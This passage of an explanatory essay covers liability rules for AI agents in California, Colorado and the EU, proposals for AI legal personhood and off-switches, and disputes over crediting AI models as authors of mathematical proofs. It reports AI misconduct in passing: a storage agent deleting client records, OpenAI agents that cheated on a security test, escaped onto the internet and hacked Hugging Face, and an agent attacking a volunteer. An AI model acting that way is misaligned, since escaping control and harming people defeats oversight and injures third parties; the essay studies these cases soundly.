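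The two arguments still differ in practice, because the first is only about the agent and the second is about what people at the company knew. The client's lawyer can test the second by asking whether anyone tried the agent out beforehand, who gave it permission to delete files, and whether it had done anything similar before. If the answers are bad for the company, claiming that it could not have foreseen the harm is a weak defence.

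The Privacy Committee also raised a problem that the rule doesn't solve. Some claims, such as fraud, require an intention to do wrong. If a chatbot invents a discount that nobody at the company meant to advertise, it is hard to say whose intention the customer should prove.

### Fault in Colorado and defects in Europe

California's rule removes one excuse but doesn't determine how a developer and a deployer should share the blame. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, requires courts to divide the blame according to how much each was at fault. This applies only when someone sues under state discrimination law over an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home, that an automated tool materially influenced. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to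 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, documented or otherwise provided for. If a firm sells software for ranking job applicants and the software discriminates, the firm may have to pay part of the damages. If an employer ranks applicants with a tool meant for summarising emails, the developer isn't liable under this rule.

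A powerful developer might try to avoid its share by making customers promise to cover its losses. The Colorado law voids such promises where the losses come from the developer's own part in the discrimination, though either company may buy insurance. But the law creates no new duty for one company to pay the other's share, so a victim may still not be fully compensated if one of them is bankrupt.

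Colorado also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a deployer must describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone. The person can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Such a rule would have made it harder for the German loan officers to hide the AI's role from their customers. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, so a customer who gets no explanation can complain but can't sue over it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

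Under both American rules, the victim must usually show that a person or company was at fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) instead bases liability on whether a *product* was defective. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December.) Software now counts as a product, and its developer counts as the manufacturer.

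Under the directive, a victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after its release. The manufacturer of Matthias's lifts couldn't escape liability merely because the lifts had changed their own settings, at least while it still controlled their software. But the executive who missed his meeting would get nothing, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and he lost only a business opportunity.

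Proving a defect in an AI system could be very difficult for an outsider, and several provisions address this:

- If the victim has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in a form that is easy to understand.
- If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

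The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Some harms may therefore go uncompensated, though far fewer than if the victim had to prove carelessness.

None of this would help the client whose records the agent deleted, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted somebody's family photographs, the owner could have claimed against the developer, but a business that loses its records has to rely on its contract or on other national law.

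If a hacker takes over an AI agent and uses it to empty someone's account, the developer can blame the hacker. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises an article by the lawyer Adrian McCullagh, who argues that developers and deployers are ordinarily liable in such cases only if they contributed to the risk, for example through poor security. Victims may find that contribution hard to prove, and McCullagh thinks lawmakers should consider strict liability or compulsory insurance. The EU directive goes some way towards this, because weak security can count as a defect and the manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink when a third party also helped to cause the damage.

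### Making the agent a legal person

All of these rules assign responsibility to a person or a company rather than to the AI system. A legislature could instead make the system a legal person, which the client could then sue. The system wouldn't have to be a moral agent. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, note that the idea of a *persona ficta*, or fictional person, is traditionally traced to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, according to which a monastery could hold certain rights without having a soul. Lawmakers have also denied personhood to enslaved people, who plainly were moral agents. We can therefore learn little about whether AI systems deserve blame from whether a state recognises them as persons.

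McCullagh argues that the phrase "AI agent" is misleading because AI systems aren't currently legal persons. Unlike the estate agent in Waldron's example, they can't give legal assent, take on duties of loyalty or hold property.

In 2017, the European Parliament explored a status of "electronic persons" for autonomous robots, so that someone or something could be held liable when a robot acted independently of its manufacturer. The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe*, a statement by a campaign group, cites this as evidence that the idea has a practical basis.

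In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more worried about violence. They expect companies to build systems that can plan as well as people and have goals that people don't share. Humans and AI systems would then compete, possibly with catastrophic results. The paper proposes giving such systems basic rights under private law, such as the right to own property and make contracts. A system that could get some of what it wanted by trading would have something to lose by fighting. A court could also fine it, though that would deter only a system that cared about its money.

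Other writers disagree about whom such rights would benefit. According to Private Law Theory's *Su and Teo, 'Can AI Agents have Rights?'*, Anna Su and Sue Anne Teo separate AI rights from questions about consciousness, and one of their arguments is that rights could counterbalance corporate power over AI. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compare robot rights to the rights of corporations and fear that companies could use robot rights to avoid accountability. Who benefited would depend largely on who controlled the system's money and chose its lawyers.

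### A separate company for every agent

List suggested that an AI system could be backed by assets or insurance, as a company is. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines what would happen if the owners of AI systems acted in their own interests in response to such a rule. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reproduces his abstract.

The first problem is that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a company runs 100 storage agents and puts each one in its own legal entity, with $1,000 in the bank. If one agent destroys records worth $100,000, the client can collect only $1,000, and the rest of the company's money is safe. Requiring each entity to hold more capital doesn't help much, because the owner can put more of its activity into each entity's name or split the business differently.

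The second problem is that many agents run on the same model. If a flaw in the model makes all 100 agents delete files in the same week, the victims lose $10 million, and the entities have $100,000 between them. Insurance normally works because most customers don't claim at the same time, but here they all would. According to Zucca, the developer is best placed to prevent the flaw, yet it bears only a small part of the harm under current rules.

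Capital requirements can also miss the worst cases. Insurers, for example, may have to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. A shared failure that happens once in 500 years falls outside that standard, so a company gains almost nothing under the rule by preventing it.

Zucca leaves open the possibility that personhood for AI could work. He would add up the liability of all the entities under one owner and make developers pay for harm from defects in their models. These measures seem sensible, but they work by tracing the entities back to the people and companies behind them. If a court has to do that anyway, it is unclear what the client gains from being able to sue the agent.

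Making an AI agent a legal person would also give defendants a way around California's rule. A defendant there can't blame an autonomous AI but can point to the fault of another "person or entity". If the agent had its own company, the defendant could blame that company.

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject personhood for AI systems but don't treat them as mere tools. In the paper discussed in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), they argue that a person or company must always be ultimately liable, but that the type of liability should depend on how transparent, predictable and closely supervised the system is. Ordinary negligence rules might be enough for a closely supervised system, while a less predictable one could warrant strict liability or a ban.

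### Companies run by AI

Hoel and Aguirre say that at least four American states already prohibit legal personhood for AI. They think this position is unstable, partly because Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run on its own. A state could therefore deny an AI system personhood and still recognise a company run only by an AI system.

Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money to influence elections. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, says that an AI running a company would inherit all of these. Strictly, the rights belong to the company and not to its manager, but a manager with no owner or board above it could use them as it liked, so the distinction might not matter much.

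Hoel and Aguirre expect that giving AI systems limited rights would lead to giving them full ones. People personify AI systems much more easily than companies, and AI systems can argue for their own rights. They can also copy themselves, so if they got the vote they could soon outnumber human voters. But allowing an AI to sign a lease doesn't oblige anyone to give it the vote. The move from limited to full rights is a prediction about politics, and it is hard to know how likely it is.

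Hoel also argues that giving AI systems rights means losing control of them, because rights exist to protect their holders from control. Alexander and Simon (2026) disagree in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. Even human rights have limits, and courts balance them against the safety of others. Alexander and Simon argue that American law would allow a compulsory off-switch even for AI systems that counted as natural persons, as long as it only suspended them, kept a copy of their weights and state, and allowed for a review. They argue that permanently deleting a system would be harder to justify.

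Their argument mainly addresses the worry about shutting down a dangerous system. It doesn't cover an AI-run company that breaks no laws and gradually buys political influence. Some of Hoel and Aguirre's own recommendations would help with that, including human control over AI systems, a register of them, and records of their decisions that people can read in court. A legislature could adopt all of these without taking a view on the slippery slope.

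### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Courts also have long experience with things that move about and cause harm without being moral agents. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard to sort AI systems roughly as medieval English law sorted animals. They would sort each system by how dangerous it is and whether someone can be held accountable for it.

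| Animal | Danger | Accountable owner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A city's advice chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that ranks emergency patients |
| Fox | Low | No | An open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Wolf | High | No | A network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

The chatbot in the first row is New York City's MyCity, which told business owners that they could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Under the proposal, the city would have to correct those answers and compensate anyone they harmed, even though nobody at City Hall wrote them. Owners of systems in the pit bull category would face closer regulation. People would mostly tolerate systems in the fox category, though someone who knowingly released a malicious model could still be liable.

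The proposal fits the storage agent fairly well, because an agent's danger depends on its permissions as well as the model. An agent that can only list folders is like a Pomeranian, but permission to delete client files makes it more like a pit bull. The company that grants this permission should then take appropriate precautions.

The line between owned and unowned systems is harder to draw. Farrar's example of a wolf-like, or unowned, system is the OpenAI agents that tried to cheat on a security test in July 2026, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI is known to have built those agents, so they seem more like escaped dogs. The anonymous OpenClaw agent that attacked a volunteer online was harder to classify, though a register of operators might have identified its owner.

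Medieval people killed wolves because wolves were dangerous, and didn't have to decide whether a wolf deserved it. A regulator could likewise shut down a runaway network of agents without deciding whether the agents were to blame. That would prevent further harm but wouldn't compensate people who had already been harmed. The EU directive allows member states to pay victims of defective products from a compensation scheme, preferably one not funded by taxes, when nobody can be held liable or those liable have no money.

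## Disputes over naming an AI system as an author

People who sign a scientific paper claim credit for it and agree to answer for it, so responsibility is settled before anything goes wrong, whereas courts usually decide it afterwards. This works well when the people who sign did the work. But AI systems now prove theorems important enough to establish a mathematician's career, and it is unclear who should sign the resulting papers.

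### What journals ask of an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends four conditions for authorship. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all of them:

1. Contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Draft the paper or critically review its intellectual content.
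3. Approve the version for publication.
4. Agree to be accountable for the whole work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

An AI system can do the work in the first two of ICMJE's conditions for authorship. It can also write "I approve this version" and "I agree to be accountable", but ICMJE excludes chatbots because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

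The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) took the same position in February 2023. COPE (2023) adds that AI tools aren't legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. If a state made an AI system a legal person, that reason would no longer apply, but the objection about responsibility still would, at least for anyone who thinks taking responsibility requires more than legal status.

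Under COPE's rule, the human authors are responsible even for the parts of a paper that an AI tool wrote. But the rule works only if there is a human author. If a model comes up with the whole argument, it fails ICMJE's fourth condition, which requires accountability for the work. The employee who typed the request may fail the first, which requires a substantial contribution, so on a strict reading the paper would have no author.

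### Claude, OpenAI and the Leiden Declaration

That situation arose in mathematics in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected to singling out the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because the whole company had contributed. Anthropic soon announced its own disproof, with a weaker bound, and a reader noted in a comment on Computational Complexity (2026) that "Claude" was now an author.

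In December, Anthropic again credited a Claude model, this time for a paper settling the invariant subspace problem. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers had read the paper, confirmed the result and improved the presentation. The claim of credit for November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more traditional. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Levent Alpöge of Anthropic as saying that he discovered the proof "working with Claude".

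Many mathematicians want only human names on papers. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) recommends that credit and responsibility go to humans, not automated systems. It grew out of a conference in the Netherlands and appeared on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,300 people had signed it by the end of July.

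OpenAI took a different view that summer, when it released ten more results from an internal version of its Astra model. The company argues in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI system would be a misrepresentation. Its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and computer-checked proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes someone who helped write the declaration and described this as taking "all responsibility and no credit".

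In this arrangement, the company accepts responsibility and gives the credit to its machine, which looks like the reverse of agency laundering, though a company that sells the machine loses little by praising it.

### Explaining the argument

When readers can't follow a proof, they expect its author to be able to explain it. Models are often good at this, and their explanations are easier to trust than in the case of the deleted records. An explanation of a proof only has to be true of the proof, and a mathematician can check it against the proof. The storage agent's account of why it chose the folder is useful only if it is true of the agent, which is hard to check.

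ICMJE expects one author to remain available after publication to respond to critiques, and a model is less able to do this. One of OpenAI's ten results goes beyond a theorem about quantum games that the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the new proof was correct but expected to need some time to digest it, and he found the model's own reasoning document "interesting but opaque". He couldn't question the model because OpenAI hadn't released it, but he could write to the person who had sent him the manuscript. A company can provide somebody to answer critiques even after it has retired the model.

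In August, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the Riemann zeta function's zeros obey the Riemann hypothesis, up from the previous proven minimum of 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that two of the company's mathematicians studied the paper and wrote a shorter account of the proof for experts.

A human name on a paper doesn't guarantee that someone can explain the work either. Alpöge said that his proof with Claude was more than 250,000 pages long, and he announced it with computer code but no written paper. One person probably couldn't explain all of it.

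### What a computer can check

All ten of OpenAI's results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Readers who can't follow such a proof may still have excellent grounds for believing it, because they don't need the author's word that the steps are valid.

Someone still has to check that the computer proved the right statement. The invariant subspace problem is, roughly, whether every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for some *Banach spaces*, which have a notion of length. The open question was about *Hilbert spaces*, which also have angles. A Lean proof about the wrong kind of space could have been free of errors and still established nothing new.

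Go Check Yourself compared the formal statement with the original problem, confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces, and ran the proof through three separate checking programs. The auditors didn't need to question the author, so it made no difference to the audit whether the author was human.

### Missing citations

Lean doesn't check whether an idea is new. One of OpenAI's ten results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised a crucial argument in the new paper from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator. The new paper presented the argument as original, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. OpenAI had also announced that nobody had made progress on the main result for these problems in at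 least a decade. It later corrected that wording and promised small updates to the paper.

A model could add a missing reference in seconds if asked, but someone has to receive the complaint, judge whether it is fair and publish a new version. A model that keeps nothing between sessions would have no record of Miller's complaint.

A company can do all of this, though it may leave much of an author's work to others. In October, Terence Tao announced a public repository where outside mathematicians could revise OpenAI's latest batch of write-ups, which had incomplete citations and unclear proofs. In *No. 031*, Torres (2026) describes the repository as a way to improve results that have no formal peer review.

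Miller called the missing citation plagiarism and saw signs of misconduct. Whether he was right depends partly on what people at OpenAI knew or should have checked, since a model can reproduce an idea from its training data without its users recognising the source. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist, thought the company's mathematicians had tried to credit earlier work properly in another of the ten results, and mostly blamed the publicity. The Leiden Declaration asks people who use AI to search actively for the sources behind a result and to state in the paper when they can't attribute it satisfactorily.

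### Interests and penalties

COPE says that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest. A model can easily write that its developer profits when people admire its proofs, and that statement would be true and worth knowing. But a journal also needs someone to confront if a declaration is false or incomplete.

A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows why. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that news of a result by him and Alpöge had reached OpenAI before the company developed its own proof. Scientific American (2026) reports that Bubeck denied using Buckmaster and Alpöge's prompt or proofs. At best, a model's output could show what was in its prompt, but not what the people who wrote the prompt had heard the week before, which was the subject of the dispute.

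Penalties are harder still to apply to a model. A researcher who commits fraud can lose her job and the trust of her colleagues, whereas Claude has no job, and if a journal banned it, Anthropic could submit the next paper under another model's name. The company has money and a reputation to lose, but one retraction would probably hurt it much less than it would hurt a researcher.

Her signature is therefore better evidence that somebody has checked the paper, if she had the time and ability to check it. If a company gave a junior mathematician a week to read 250 pages and then put her name on them, she would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for a system she barely controlled.

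### Human authors who can't answer either

The philosopher Neil Levy accepts that AI systems can't take responsibility for papers but denies that this disqualifies them as authors under current practice. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, Levy (2024) points out that a medical study may have dozens of authors at many sites, including a statistician who barely understands the hypothesis. Sometimes nobody understands every part well enough to vouch for the whole.

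Perhaps ICMJE only wants authors who can get questions investigated. Levy replies that an administrator could do that without having taken part in the research. He sees three ways out:

- **Drop accountability:** anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution is an author, which probably includes some AI systems.
- **Enforce it strictly:** only people who can vouch for the whole paper are authors, so many scientists lose that status and some papers have no authors.
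- **Make it local:** each author answers only for their own contribution. This keeps most human authors and still excludes AI systems.

Local accountability fits large projects best, but it doesn't help with a proof that came entirely from a model, because no person made that contribution and so no person would answer for it. The statistician's case also differs from the model's. She can answer questions about her statistics and her co-authors can answer other questions, whereas a paper signed only "Claude" lists nobody who can be held accountable.

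A paper signed "OpenAI" at least identifies a legal person, but not which people to ask about the work. ICMJE lets a group sign under one name if the group also identifies the members who take responsibility. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a publisher of computer science research, has stricter rules. As reproduced in Silicon Reckoner, they require every author to be an identifiable human being and don't currently allow collective authorship.

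Under the same rules, if an author dies before publication, the ACM may still list her as a co-author with her family's or estate's permission. The ACM is therefore already willing to credit someone who did the work but can't be held accountable for it, as long as a co-author can be.

### Whether the model deserves the credit

The best argument for naming a model as an author is that the byline should be accurate. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, imagines an AI system that reads the literature, picks problems and produces computer-checked solutions by itself. He thinks a human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Geordie Williamson signed the Leiden Declaration but commented on its site that allowing only human authors was "already (!) unrealistic".

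Gowers is persuasive about credit but less so about responsibility. He argues that a formal check would leave no serious doubt about correctness, but Miller complained about a result that came with a formal check, and somebody still had to answer for where the ideas came from.

Michael Harris, a mathematician who helped write the declaration, discusses Gowers's objection in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*. Harris thinks only something that intends to be an author should count as one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the blocks wouldn't be its author. He is right about the blocks, but a model that tries an approach, abandons it and finds a better one is much more like a mathematician than like the blocks, whatever it does or doesn't intend. Harris admits that his analysis won't settle the matter. He regards authorship as a social convention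 and thinks the choice of who counts as an author is political.

A byline that says "Claude" tells readers where the argument came from, but it also names a product and leaves out the mathematicians whose work the model learned from. Human-only bylines don't fully protect those mathematicians' credit either. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, notes that mathematicians usually cite the work they use directly and not the work behind it, so human credit will fade as AI-generated proofs build on one another.

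### A record of who did it and a record of who vouches for it

Most of this conflict comes from using a single list of names to show both who produced a paper and who answers for it. A paper could instead state separately who or what produced each part and who answers for it. Physicists tried a clumsy version of this in February 2026. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a paper by four physicists that also lists Kevin Weil, an OpenAI employee, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. That puts a human name in the model's place without making clear whether Weil answers for the model's work.

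For OpenAI's paper on packing balls, separate records might look like this:

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Finding the proof | An internal version of Astra |
| An earlier argument that the proof relies on | Miller and a collaborator, in 2016 |
| Preparing the manuscript | OpenAI staff, using the same model |
| Vouching for correctness | OpenAI, supported by a Lean proof |
| Vouching for the citations | Nobody by name |

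The blank in the last row is easy to miss when the byline is a single name. An editor who noticed it could refuse to publish the paper until a person agreed to fill it.

Mathematicians have begun to record their use of AI. The share of math preprints acknowledging it rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% of August's preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

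Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. He begins the essay by disclosing that he used a chatbot to check facts and to recall words he could define but not remember, and that he wrote all of the text himself. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* already treats failure to disclose as possible misconduct.

Separating the records could weaken the incentive to be careful. An author who wants credit for a theorem has a reason to get it right, because she will also be blamed if it is wrong. If the model gets the credit, the person who vouches for its proof still risks the blame and may get nothing for months of checking. As a partial remedy, Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests ignoring everything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce and crediting people for the rest, including choosing the problem and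 taking responsibility for the mathematics. Universities would then have to count careful checking in hiring and promotion, or few mathematicians could justify spending time on it.
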